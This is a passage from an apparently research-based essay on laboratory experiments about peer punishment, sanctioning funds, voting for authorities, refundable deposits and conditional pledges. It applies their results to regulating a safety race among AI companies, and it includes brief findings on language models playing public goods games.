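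In the groups with both options, players used the fund slightly more than peer punishment even while the fund was lenient. Once the fund became strict, a majority of the group paid into it in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

Introducing the strict fund cut earnings by about a third in groups that had no other form of punishment, to roughly €0.51 a round, not much more than the €0.40 for staying out. When everybody contributes and pays €0.50 to the fund, each player keeps only €0.55. Peer punishment allowed average earnings of up to €0.79.

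As in the model, a player lost money by being the only one to stop paying into the fund. With four other supporters, stopping saved the player €0.50 but brought fines of €4. The group would have gained by abandoning the fund together, but the rules gave players no way to make that decision jointly. The fund's popularity is therefore weak evidence that players thought it was worth the money.

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) instead let players sort themselves into separate games. The 238 players, first-year students in Vienna, formed 18 groups of 12 to 14 and played 50 rounds. Before each round, they chose a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or sat out. Those who joined a game played with everyone in their group who had chosen it. The fund was lenient in half the groups and strict in the other half.

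| | Groups offered a lenient fund | Groups offered a strict fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chose peer punishment, first round | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Chose the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

Of the nine groups that were offered a strict fund, six settled on it and three settled on peer punishment. No group settled on a lenient fund, and players who tried one paid to support it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions.

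Players earned about the same under the two kinds of punishment. With full cooperation, a player gains 2 units a round under peer punishment and 1.5 under the fund, which costs each player half a unit. In the groups offered a strict fund, players actually gained 1.49 under peer punishment and 1.46 under the fund. Under the fund, they gained nearly the maximum, while under peer punishment, free-riding and penalties used up the half unit they saved by not paying for a fund.

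In the same groups, only 9 per cent of decisions in the peer punishment game were to punish. Punishers gained 0.78 a round, compared with 1.77 for contributors who did not punish. These few punishers were enough to hold free-riding to 16 per cent, but an industry with five leading companies might not contain any. If each company punished 9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an offence would go unpunished about 62 per cent of the time.

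There may also be a case for combining peer and institutional punishment. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, when the fund was lenient, groups with both kinds of punishment contributed more than groups with only a fund. A player tempted to free-ride did not know whether anyone had paid into the fund, and even if nobody had, other players could still punish the free-rider afterwards. An AI regulator with a small budget might benefit in the same way if rivals can refuse to work with an offender.

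### Voting for an authority

Each supporter of the fund in that experiment paid €0.50, however many others paid. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, made the cost more realistic by letting taxpayers share it. Their 125 students in Kiel played nearly the same game in groups of five, without peer punishment. One taxpayer was enough to set up a strict authority, which fined every free-rider €1. A lone taxpayer paid €0.55 for it, while five taxpayers paid €0.15 each.

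When the cost was shared, a strict authority, which also fined tax evaders, raised the share of players who contributed to the common project from 61 to 97 per cent and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 a round. The institution's cost probably explains most of the contrast with the earlier experiment, since the full contribution to a strict fund took nearly half of the €1.05 that cooperation could yield in that experiment and a seventh in this one.

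After players had tried both the strict and the lenient authority, Hilbe and colleagues let them choose between the two. In 15 groups, the players voted once, and the majority's choice bound everyone for the last 15 rounds. Twelve of these groups voted for the strict authority. In the other ten groups, each player chose an authority anew every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. At first, most players in eight of these ten groups chose the lenient authority, although all ten groups had earned more under the strict one. Many players said afterwards that they had hoped everyone would play fair without an authority to make them.

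This hope rarely came true. Players who moved freely earned €0.64 a round, compared with €0.86 for players in the groups that voted. They did learn, and by the last five rounds more than half were choosing the strict authority. Unlike free movement, the vote bound the minority and lasted for 15 rounds, so it is hard to tell which difference helped more.

An AI company that can leave a safety scheme every year, or move its work to a country without one, is in much the same position as the players who chose anew each round. A binding law is more like the vote, except that companies do not choose the authority that regulates them, while the public has a say.

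### How much an authority can cost

These funds still depended on individuals deciding to pay. Governments more often fix a penalty in advance and charge everyone for enforcing it. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (a 2011 working paper, published as an article in 2014), Markussen, Putterman and Tyran had groups choose between such a scheme and punishment by peers.

The 260 students in Copenhagen played the basic public goods game with 20 tokens each, but in fixed groups of five instead of four. Full cooperation therefore gave everyone 40 points a round instead of 32, while universal free-riding still gave them 20. Under peer punishment, a student could spend one point to take four from another student.

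The formal scheme automatically fined players for every token they kept. The strong version took 0.8 points per token, or 16 points from someone who kept everything, which was more than the 12 points gained by free-riding. The weak version took 0.4 points per token, or at most 8 points, so free-riding was still profitable. Every member also paid a fee each round to keep the scheme running, even if nobody kept any tokens. The fee was either 2 or 8 points, which was 10 or 40 per cent of the maximum gain from cooperation.

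Groups voted six times, between two options each time, and lived with the result for four rounds. At first about 80 per cent of them preferred no punishment at all to punishment by peers. By the last vote they had some experience of the alternatives, and chose as follows between formal fines and peer punishment:

| Formal scheme on offer | Groups choosing it over peers | Earnings per round with formal fines | Earnings per round with peer punishment |
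|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fine, fee of 2 | 57% | 36.2 | 38.7 |
| Strong fine, fee of 8 | 33% | 29.5 | 37.1 |
| Weak fine, fee of 2 | 29% | 30.2 | 36.8 |
| Weak fine, fee of 8 | None | – | 29.6 |

A majority chose formal fines only when the fines were strong and cheap, and even then the groups that chose peer punishment earned slightly more. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so their earnings do not show what would have happened if every group had chosen peer punishment.

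A purely selfish player should vote for the strong fine at either fee, because otherwise nobody would contribute. In practice, groups offered the strong fine at the higher fee still contributed about 11 tokens each in later rounds without punishment, and earned about 31 points. Under the strong fine, they contributed about 19 tokens each and earned about 39 points before the fee. The fee of 8 points therefore cancelled the gain from the fine.

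Kamei and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Brown University, in which the formal scheme either was free or carried a fee of 5 points, a quarter of the possible gain from cooperation. Groups chose formal fines in 86 per cent of votes when the scheme was free and in 28 per cent when it carried the fee. Those that chose formal fines also had to decide what to fine and how heavily. In later rounds, players contributed more than 90 per cent of their tokens under either kind of punishment. Earnings in those rounds were about equal when the formal scheme was free, and higher with peer punishment when it carried the fee.

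Voting also made it harder for players to punish cooperators. About 13 per cent of individual votes were to fine contributions instead of free-riding. In the sessions where everyone had first tried peer punishment, players who had used it against high contributors were more likely to vote this way. Under peer punishment each of them could act alone, but in a vote they were nearly always outvoted, and almost 98 per cent of group decisions were to fine free-riding. About 90 per cent of those decisions set a fine high enough to deter it. This protection depends on such voters being a minority. If most members of an AI industry body were cutting corners, they could vote for lax rules.

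The salaries of an AI regulator's staff would be very small compared with what the leading companies spend, but delay could be a much larger burden. A licensing process that held up every release by several months would burden careful developers too, as the fee did in the experiments, and companies might then have good reason to prefer informal arrangements.

The formal schemes also caught every offence, which no AI regulator will do. If a scheme caught only half of them, the strong fine of 0.8 would cost a free-rider 0.4 per token on average, the same as the weak one. In Copenhagen, the weak fine with a low fee lost most of its votes to peer punishment, and players earned about 18 per cent less under it. Peers who missed half the offences would also deter less, so the comparison depends on who can detect more of them. An AI regulator with a right to inspect unreleased models would see far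 more than a rival could.

*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt, 2009) found that letting only one member of a group punish raised cooperation as much as letting every member punish, and left the group with higher profits. Several people punishing the same offence may be wasteful. Among AI companies, however, the sole punisher would also be competing with the companies it punished.

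### Sanctions that people choose and sanctions that others impose

Peer punishment worked better in Copenhagen and at Brown than in many earlier experiments, and one reason may be that groups had voted for it. Markussen and colleagues tested this by having a computer assign the rules in some sessions. Groups that had voted for peer punishment contributed 18.8 tokens each and earned 35.6 points a round. Groups given the same rules in the same order, but without a vote, contributed 14.8 and earned 22.7. The comparison covers only ten groups, though Markussen and colleagues found no sign that the players who voted for peer punishment were more cooperative from the start.

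The weak fine also worked better when groups voted for it, even though it should not have changed the behaviour of selfish players. Groups that voted for it contributed 13.7 tokens, and groups that had it imposed contributed 11.5. Markussen and colleagues suggest that players took the vote as a sign that the others meant to cooperate. An AI company might also support a weak penalty to avoid a stronger one, and its rivals would know this.

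Kamei and colleagues found a similar gap for peer punishment, of more than 6 tokens, but it was statistically weak. They also saw signs that more cooperative players were choosing peer punishment, which would explain part of the gap without any effect of the vote itself.

The right to choose also matters when a central authority does the punishing. In 2011 Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran an experiment with Ugandan farmers in which one person held the power to punish. Hilbe and colleagues report that groups contributed more when they had elected this person than when the person was picked at random. A regulator that AI companies regard as legitimate may therefore achieve more with the same legal powers. Letting the companies elect the regulator would be a risky way to gain that legitimacy, because the people an accident would harm would have no vote.

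### Retaliation, poor information and bribery

Most of these comparisons leave out the problems that could make each kind of punishment fail badly. Zhang and colleagues deliberately ruled out retaliation, which threatens peer punishment, and corruption, which threatens authorities. Traulsen and colleagues did not let players single out an individual. The players in Copenhagen did not know who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. Even so, those who had lost points after contributing more than most of their group were more likely to vote for formal fines over peer punishment.

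Kamei and colleagues did let some players see who had punished them and remember it in later rounds. Peer punishment remained popular and worked at least as well as before. However, these players had no separate opportunity to retaliate immediately after being punished. AI companies would have one, as did the players in the experiment by Nikiforakis, where retaliation did so much harm.

Poor information can make a central authority more attractive. Andreas Nicklisch, Kristoffel Grechenig and Christian Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with central and with peer punishment, and varied how well they could see each other's contributions. When contributions were fully visible, the central authority did no better than peers. When they were hard to observe, many players moved to the central authority, provided that it seldom punished cooperators. This result fits the earlier calculation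 in which mistaken penalties cancelled the gains from cooperation. It also suggests that an AI regulator with uncertain evidence should require good proof before it fines anyone, even if more offenders then escape.

Bribery can make an authority's power to punish harmful to the group. In an experiment that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2017, players could offer money to the leader who decided on punishments. This option reduced contributions to the common project by about a quarter, and leaders with more power to punish then obtained lower contributions. Making the leader's dealings public raised contributions in some conditions, but lowered them where leaders were weak and the project yielded little.

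AI companies can have an effect similar to bribing an inspector by offering the inspector a well-paid job later, or by giving money to politicians who control the regulator's budget. Companies gain more from escaping stronger penalties, so a government that raises penalties has more reason to protect the people who impose them from such influence.

### Language models that choose whether to have sanctions

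Researchers have begun to run such experiments with language models instead of people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each copy chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group where nobody could do so. Neither group had a central authority.

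| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three models in the table, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the others, and two of them often avoided the group with sanctions. Joining that group did not guarantee cooperation, since o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it and still kept almost half its tokens. The most cooperative models gave rewards and hardly punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

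Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell the models what to aim for, so some of the differences may come from how each model guessed the purpose of the game. For example, a model that took it for a test of clever play would free-ride. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Herrmann and colleagues' game on models from the Qwen 2.5 family, in 360 combinations of size and settings. People's contributions fall from round to round when nobody can punish, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size. The models also kept contributing when told that a round was the last. Punishment helps groups of people mainly by preventing the decline in contributions. The absence of that decline in the models is another reason not to treat them as substitutes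 for people, and it makes them a poor test of how well a sanction would work on a company's directors.

### The comparisons side by side

The table covers the experiments with human players. "Strict" again means that non-payers face fines too.

| Study | Punishers compared | Who paid | Contributions | Net earnings | What the result turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | Fund and peers | Each supporter of the fund; each peer punisher | Most players contributed under both | Up to €0.79 with peers; about €0.51 with a strict fund | Whether the fund was strict |
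| Zhang and colleagues | Fund and peers | Each supporter of the fund; each peer punisher | 88% of decisions with a strict fund on offer; 49% with a lenient one | Gains of 1.49 with peers and 1.46 with a strict fund | Whether the fund was strict |
| Hilbe and colleagues | Strict and lenient authority | Taxpayers, who shared the cost | 97% of players under the strict authority; 61% under the lenient one | €0.86 strict; €0.63 lenient | A single binding vote or a new choice each round |
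| Markussen and colleagues | Automatic fines and peers | Every member, through a fee; each peer punisher | About 95% of tokens with strong fines; similar with peers | With strong fines, 36.2 at a fee of 2 and 29.5 at a fee of 8; with peers, 38.7 and 37.1 | The fee and the strength of the fine |
| Kamei and colleagues | Automatic fines and peers | Every member, through a fee and a share of the cost of each fine; each peer punisher | Above 90% of tokens under both in later rounds | About equal without a fee; higher with peers at a fee of 5 | Whether there was a fee |
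| O'Gorman and colleagues | One member and all members | Whoever punished | Equal | Higher with one punisher | How many could punish |

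## Experiments on binding oneself in advance

People who promise to cooperate tend to cooperate more than people who make no promise. This may be a selection effect, in which people who already intended to cooperate are more willing to promise. Alternatively, the promise itself may change the behaviour of those who make it or those who hear it. If an AI safety agreement attracted only developers who were already careful, all of them could comply without the agreement having changed anyone's behaviour.

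A commitment can change how people behave, and it can attract people who would have behaved safely anyway. Comparing people who committed with people who didn't mixes these two effects. Experimenters can separate them by offering only some groups the chance to commit. If those groups do better as a whole, including members who refused to commit, then the offer changed somebody's behaviour.

### Pledges that nobody enforces

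Talking before a game makes people more cooperative even when nothing they say is binding. In *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) considered whether this happens because discussion makes people feel that they belong to a group or because it leads them to make commitments. The second explanation would be more encouraging for AI races, since rival companies are unlikely to feel much group loyalty. Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, studied pledges that bound players to different degrees. Later experiments cover most of the range from pledges that players can break without penalty to pledges that they cannot break.

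Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether having others judge the pledges helps, as under the Paris climate agreement. Each of five players had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everybody lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so 100 chips removed it. A €1 chip beyond the fiftieth was therefore worth only €0.45 to its owner but €2.25 to the five players together.

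The players chose a target for the group, announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. In 29 of the 39 groups, they also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do. Some of these groups did this before contributing, some between the two stages, and some at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

With or without grades, players pledged less than their targets required and contributed less than they had pledged. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most, by 19 per cent, when the grading came at the end. That reduced the average probability of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent, though with so few groups the difference could be due to chance.

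Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but of those who pledged a lot, some gave a lot and others very little. A low pledge was therefore better evidence of a player's intentions than a high one. Other things equal, players gave 0.31 chips more for each extra chip they had pledged, and 0.77 more for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average. The link between pledging and giving may be mostly selection, since people who plan to give more can honestly pledge more. The link with expectations suggests that pledges change behaviour mainly by changing what people expect of one another, and players did expect more when the others had pledged more.

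Those expectations were fragile. The six least successful groups averaged between one and two players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that more cooperative players then cut their own contributions. Players in this experiment could see exactly who had kept their word. Reviewers of an AI company's safety pledge would find it much harder to tell whether the company had kept it, so their disapproval would probably have even less effect.

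### Deposits

People can bind themselves to a promise by paying a deposit that they lose if they break it. Gerber and Wichardt (2009) proposed such a scheme in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*. Players are asked to pay the deposit before anyone contributes. If everyone pays, each player who then contributes the agreed share gets the deposit back immediately. If anyone refuses to pay, all deposits are refunded and the group plays the ordinary game.

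In the basic public goods game with four players, free-riding gains a player 12 tokens. Suppose that each player also has some savings and pays a deposit of 13 tokens out of them. If the other three are willing to pay the deposit and contribute, the fourth can expect:

| What the fourth player does | Income from the game | Deposit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the deposit and contributes | 32 | Returned | 32 |
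| Pays the deposit and keeps all 20 tokens | 44 | Lost | 31 |
| Refuses to pay, so that nobody contributes | 20 | None | 20 |

A selfish player would therefore both sign and comply. Signing is also safe, because the money comes back if somebody else refuses.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in the laboratory. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, and the agreement took effect only if enough of them joined. Members then chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back. When an agreement needed every player, groups achieved nearly all of the possible gain from cooperation, which required nearly all groups to reach agreement and nearly all members to comply. Deposits worked far less well, and sometimes did harm, when an agreement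 needed only some of the players.

A deposit removes any doubt about whether anyone will punish the offender, because the offender has already paid. Nobody has to be angry or brave enough to impose a punishment, and no court has to collect money from a company that has moved it abroad or gone bankrupt. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, recommends deposits for treaties on these grounds, since no body is strong enough to punish a sovereign state.

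Someone must still hold the deposits and decide who gets them back. The holder might return a deposit after a breach to avoid conflict with a powerful company, or might find breaches too readily if it could keep the money. Giving forfeited deposits to the other developers would also be risky, because they would profit from accusing one another. Deposits therefore depend on good evidence as much as fines do and, like fines, must be larger if some breaches go unnoticed.

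Large deposits tie up a lot of money, but Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, show that players can build them up in instalments. They study games with a known last round, in which selfish players would normally never cooperate. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so everyone expects betrayal there. Players then have nothing to lose by betraying each other in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the proposed scheme, players can pay a neutral intermediary after each round, and they get the total back at the end unless they have broken the agreement. They never have to commit to future payments, because paying is in their interest at each stage. Only the intermediary has to make a commitment, which is to follow a refund rule it announces before play begins.

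In ten rounds of the basic game, for example, a player who free-rides in the ninth gains 12 tokens but loses 12 in the tenth, when the others stop contributing. Even a tiny deposit then makes free-riding in the ninth round a net loss. The deposit has to cover the whole 12 tokens only in the last round, so players could pay most of it just before then. Paying it all at the start costs more, because players go without the money for longer.

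The last round matters more in an AI race than in these games, because a company about to finish first has little further need of its rivals' cooperation and a very large prize within reach. Its stake would have to be large at that point, so its instalments could grow as its systems became more capable. But the company would also be increasingly tempted to stop paying, and the scheme works only if its rivals promptly stop holding back when it misses a payment.

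Deposits can help even when they are too small to deter a selfish player. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that agreements with such small deposits still raised contributions, and that agreements with deposits remained very effective when players were unsure how much the public good was worth. They think that paying the deposit helps players coordinate. This may be because someone who intends to cheat loses money by signing, so each payment is some evidence of good intentions and makes contributing more attractive to the others. This would work less well for AI, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could easily afford a small deposit.

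### Joining a group that can punish

People can also bind themselves by joining a group whose members face sanctions. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, which researchers later adapted for language models, most players avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all chose it by the final rounds. The tendency of cooperative players to choose that group cannot explain much of the cooperation at that stage, because the group then included most of the players who had started in the other one.

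Voluntary membership can also work through the threat to leave. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, distinguish this threat, which can discipline free-riders who are already partners, from selection on entry, which lets cooperative people find each other. AI developers cannot easily use either, because a company that leaves an agreement is still racing against its former partners.

Players who stayed out of the group with sanctions in the 2006 experiment also gained nothing from the cooperation inside it. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, point out that this removes much of the difficulty, and designed an experiment in which outsiders do benefit. Groups of four in Amsterdam played the basic game for 20 rounds with the same partners. At the start of each round, players said whether they would bind themselves to contribute all 20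 tokens. Those who were willing learned how many others had agreed, then voted on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against stopped it. If they went ahead, they shared a cost of 2 points and had to contribute everything, while outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

If outsiders contribute nothing, the earnings are as follows. The last column shows how often the willing players actually went ahead.

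| Willing players | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| Two | 15 | 36 | 3% |

Three selfish players should go ahead without the fourth, since each would then earn 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth should expect this and stay out. In practice, three willing players usually gave up the agreement rather than let the fourth profit at their expense. In other sessions, each token returned 0.65 to every player instead of 0.4. An agreement among three would then have earned each of them 38.3 points instead of 20, but they still went ahead only 37 per cent of the time.

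Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness. It may also have been a threat, because the same four people would meet again in the next round and a player who stayed out might learn to join. Whatever the motive, it made staying out much less profitable. When no agreement formed in the sessions with a return of 0.4, players contributed about 4 tokens and earned about 22.5 points. If the other three were willing, a player who stayed out could therefore expect roughly 27.5 points, compared with 28.7 for one who joined. Staying out would have earned 44 points if the other three had always gone ahead.

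The option of forming an agreement raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens when the return was 0.4. These averages include players who refused, so the increase reflects a change in behaviour and not just the selection of cooperative people. When the return was 0.65, contributions were already high, and the rise from 12.4 to 14.1 could be due to chance. In those sessions, groups that failed to agree contributed only 8.5 tokens. Less cooperative groups may have been more likely to fail, or the failure may have made players less willing to contribute.

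Because members could not break their word, the experiment mainly tests whether people will join. In further sessions, members could keep tokens and pay a penalty, and the results were similar once players had learned the rules. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* studies both staying out and breaking an agreement, and reports that punishing members who broke an agreement did not improve compliance unless staying out was also penalised.

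Agreements that need only some players to join also give each player a reason to wait for others. Theory predicts, as McEvoy describes in *Not it*, that players should rush to opt out first, leaving the burden to those who have not yet decided. An AI company might similarly announce early that it would never sign, forcing its rivals to choose between a weaker agreement and none.

### Binding promises, with and without conditions

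Letting players commit themselves in advance does not always increase cooperation. In *The voluntary provision of a public good with binding multi-round commitments* (2006), players in groups of four could commit themselves before each block of five rounds to a minimum contribution in every round of the block. They could not break these commitments, but average contributions were no higher than without this option. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers played a repeated game in pairs, and cooperation fell when they could publicly commit themselves to their actions.

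Unconditional promises to contribute may fail because others lose nothing by exploiting the person who makes them. Such a promise would help only if it inspired others to do the same, or if they had doubted that anyone would start.

Making each player's commitment conditional on what the others offer changes the incentive to contribute. Suppose the four players in the basic game agree that everyone will contribute the lowest amount that any of them offers. If three have offered 20 tokens, each token the fourth adds to an offer raises every player's contribution by one, so the fourth gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, instead of the 0.4 that a lone contribution returns. Offering a lot also carries no risk, because no player has to give more than the lowest offer. Even selfish players therefore do best by offering everything. But a single player who offers nothing reduces everyone's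 contribution to zero.

The economists Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels published an experiment on common commitments in 2021, with climate negotiations in mind. Their players differed in what they stood to gain and lose by contributing. Players cooperated more when they negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to all than when each negotiated their own. The single commitment also did better than a more complex one tailored to each player's circumstances. This held with or without enforcement, though enforcement helped. For AI, a uniform rule might be a fixed period of outside testing before every release. It would be easier to negotiate than a separate safety plan for each company, but the same delay would hurt a small company more than a rich one, and a company in the lead might think any uniform rule favours those behind it.

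People may still not bother to sign if they expect others to refuse. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes an experiment in which several owners had to agree to sell before a project could proceed, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. In one version, owners who agreed received a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, 35 per cent more owners were selling and projects reached the required number nearly twice as often as without the bonus. Whoever offers the bonus pays it only when an agreement fails. A government or foundation could make the same offer to AI companies that sign a safety agreement.

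### Three developers who each wait for the other two

A conditional pledge among three AI developers can be worked through by extending the race model to three companies, with the same numbers as before and a probability of disaster of 0.6. Slowing down here means taking every precaution. The average payoffs per round are:

| Companies that slow down | Each of them earns | Each company that races earns |
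|---|---|---|
| All three | 33.7 | – |
| Two | 0.1 | 60.7 |
| One | 0 | 30.6 |
| None | – | 20.5 |

Without an agreement, each company does better by racing, whatever the other two do, so all three race and earn 20.5 each. If one company unconditionally promises to slow down and keeps its promise, the other two still race and earn 30.6 each, while the company that slowed down earns nothing.

Each company may now sign a pledge that commits it to slow down only if the other two also sign. If two have signed, the third earns 33.7 by signing and 20.5 by refusing, because its refusal frees the other two to race. It can no longer earn 60.7 by racing against two careful rivals. Signing is also safe, since a company that signs alone is free to race and earns 20.5 as before.

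If each of the three companies promises to slow down once it sees the others slowing down, all three can wait forever without breaking their word. The promises should therefore depend on signatures, with all three companies slowing down from the same date once the last has signed.

There are still two stable outcomes, one where all three companies sign and one where none do, because a company that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing. Even a small bonus for signing an agreement that fails would remove the outcome where none sign, and nobody would have to pay the bonus if all three signed.

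An agreement between only two of the three would leave those two with 0.1 each, instead of the 20.5 each would earn with no agreement. In the Amsterdam experiment, by contrast, three of the four players could still profit from an agreement without the fourth. In a race, a single company outside the agreement can take the whole prize, so laboratory results on partial agreements in public goods games may overstate how well such agreements would work for AI.

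The pledge also doesn't stop a company from signing and then racing in secret, which would earn it 60.7 a round instead of 33.7. Even if the other two found out after one round and began to race too, the cheat would keep its small lead and win. A deposit could remove the temptation. If detection were certain, the deposit would have to exceed the cheat's gain of 27 a round over the 67 rounds it needs to finish, or about 1,800 in all. That is a little over half of the 3,333 each company would receive from the prize if all three were careful. If the others detected only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed 3,600, which is more than a company's whole share.

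Without a deposit, the three companies can learn very little from the signatures about who means to be careful, because a company that plans to cheat has even more reason to sign than an honest one. A large enough deposit, combined with reliable inspection, would make such a company lose by signing unless it changed its plans. If it still preferred to race, it would have to refuse openly, and the other two would know before they slowed down.

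## Experiments that put people and language models in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race. Unlike public goods games, a race has a finish line, so it can show how people behave when one competitor is about to take nearly everything. *Humans Are More Diverse* repeats that race with language models.

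### A race between two people

Each participant acted as a company with one rival. In every round, both simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more in that round whatever the rival did (2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one). From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races averaged about nine rounds. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

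The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

Two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 27 units each when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent, so players at both of these risk levels faced the dilemma of the race model. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, two unsafe players could expect 61 units each, slightly more than two safe players.

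Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The table shows how often people played unsafe after the first round, beside the prediction that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports for an imitation model at its standard settings.

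| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

The model came close to the data only when its simulated players paid little attention to success and often switched at random. People did play unsafe more often at 10 per cent than at the higher levels. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results and recruited it later, with a different mix of nationalities, which makes this comparison less reliable.

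Players behaved much the same whether the maximum risk of loss was 60 or 90 per cent, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to deter unsafe development with bigger penalties. For a winner who was always unsafe, the higher risk cut the chance of keeping the money from 40 to 10 per cent. However, the loss came only at the end, its risk grew a little with each unsafe round, and it applied only to winners. People might respond more to a penalty that came straight after the offence, as it does in most experiments on punishment.

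### After a rival's unsafe move

After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in the order of moves. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.61). A player who chose unsafe development half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. Among players who had just played unsafe, the odds were about 2.7 times as high, though the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

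Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than tests of registered predictions, because researchers who search their data for patterns can try many combinations, and some will look significant by chance. The estimate also depended on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a method that allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others. With that method, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

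The rivals' moves were also not assigned at random, so events in rounds two to four may explain both a rival's unsafe move in round five and the player's own unsafe move in round six. Pairing people with a computer that moved at random would remove this problem.

The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated odds rose slightly with a larger lead. A player who expects to lose also has little reason to be careful under these rules, because unsafe rounds pay more and only winners can suffer a setback.

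### Retaliation as punishment

Answering an unsafe move with another is not peer punishment in the usual sense, because it pays. It raises the retaliator's income for the round from 0.6 to 2, and lowers the rival's only from 2.4 to 2. Its deterrent force comes from the prize. The game's rules allow a calculation of what a player can expect by making one unsafe move at the start and copying the rival's previous move after that:

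| The rival | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays safe whatever happens | 102 | 97 |
| Starts safe, then copies | 62 | 47 |

Staying safe with a safe rival is worth 59. Against a rival that never retaliates, a single unsafe move gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to take the whole prize at little risk. Against a rival that copies, the two players take turns being unsafe, so the one who was unsafe first often has to share the prize and runs a much larger risk of losing it. Retaliation therefore deters the first unsafe move at 90 per cent but narrowly fails to deter it at 60. This matches Fernández Domingos and Han's own analysis, in which starting safe and then copying was the only stable strategy of the four they considered at 90 per cent, and was not stable at 60.

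This resembles the threat of retaliatory racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can also prolong unsafe behaviour. Unless one of them forgives, two players who copy each other are never both safe in the same round again after one unsafe move, and if both are unsafe in the same round, they stay unsafe until the race ends.

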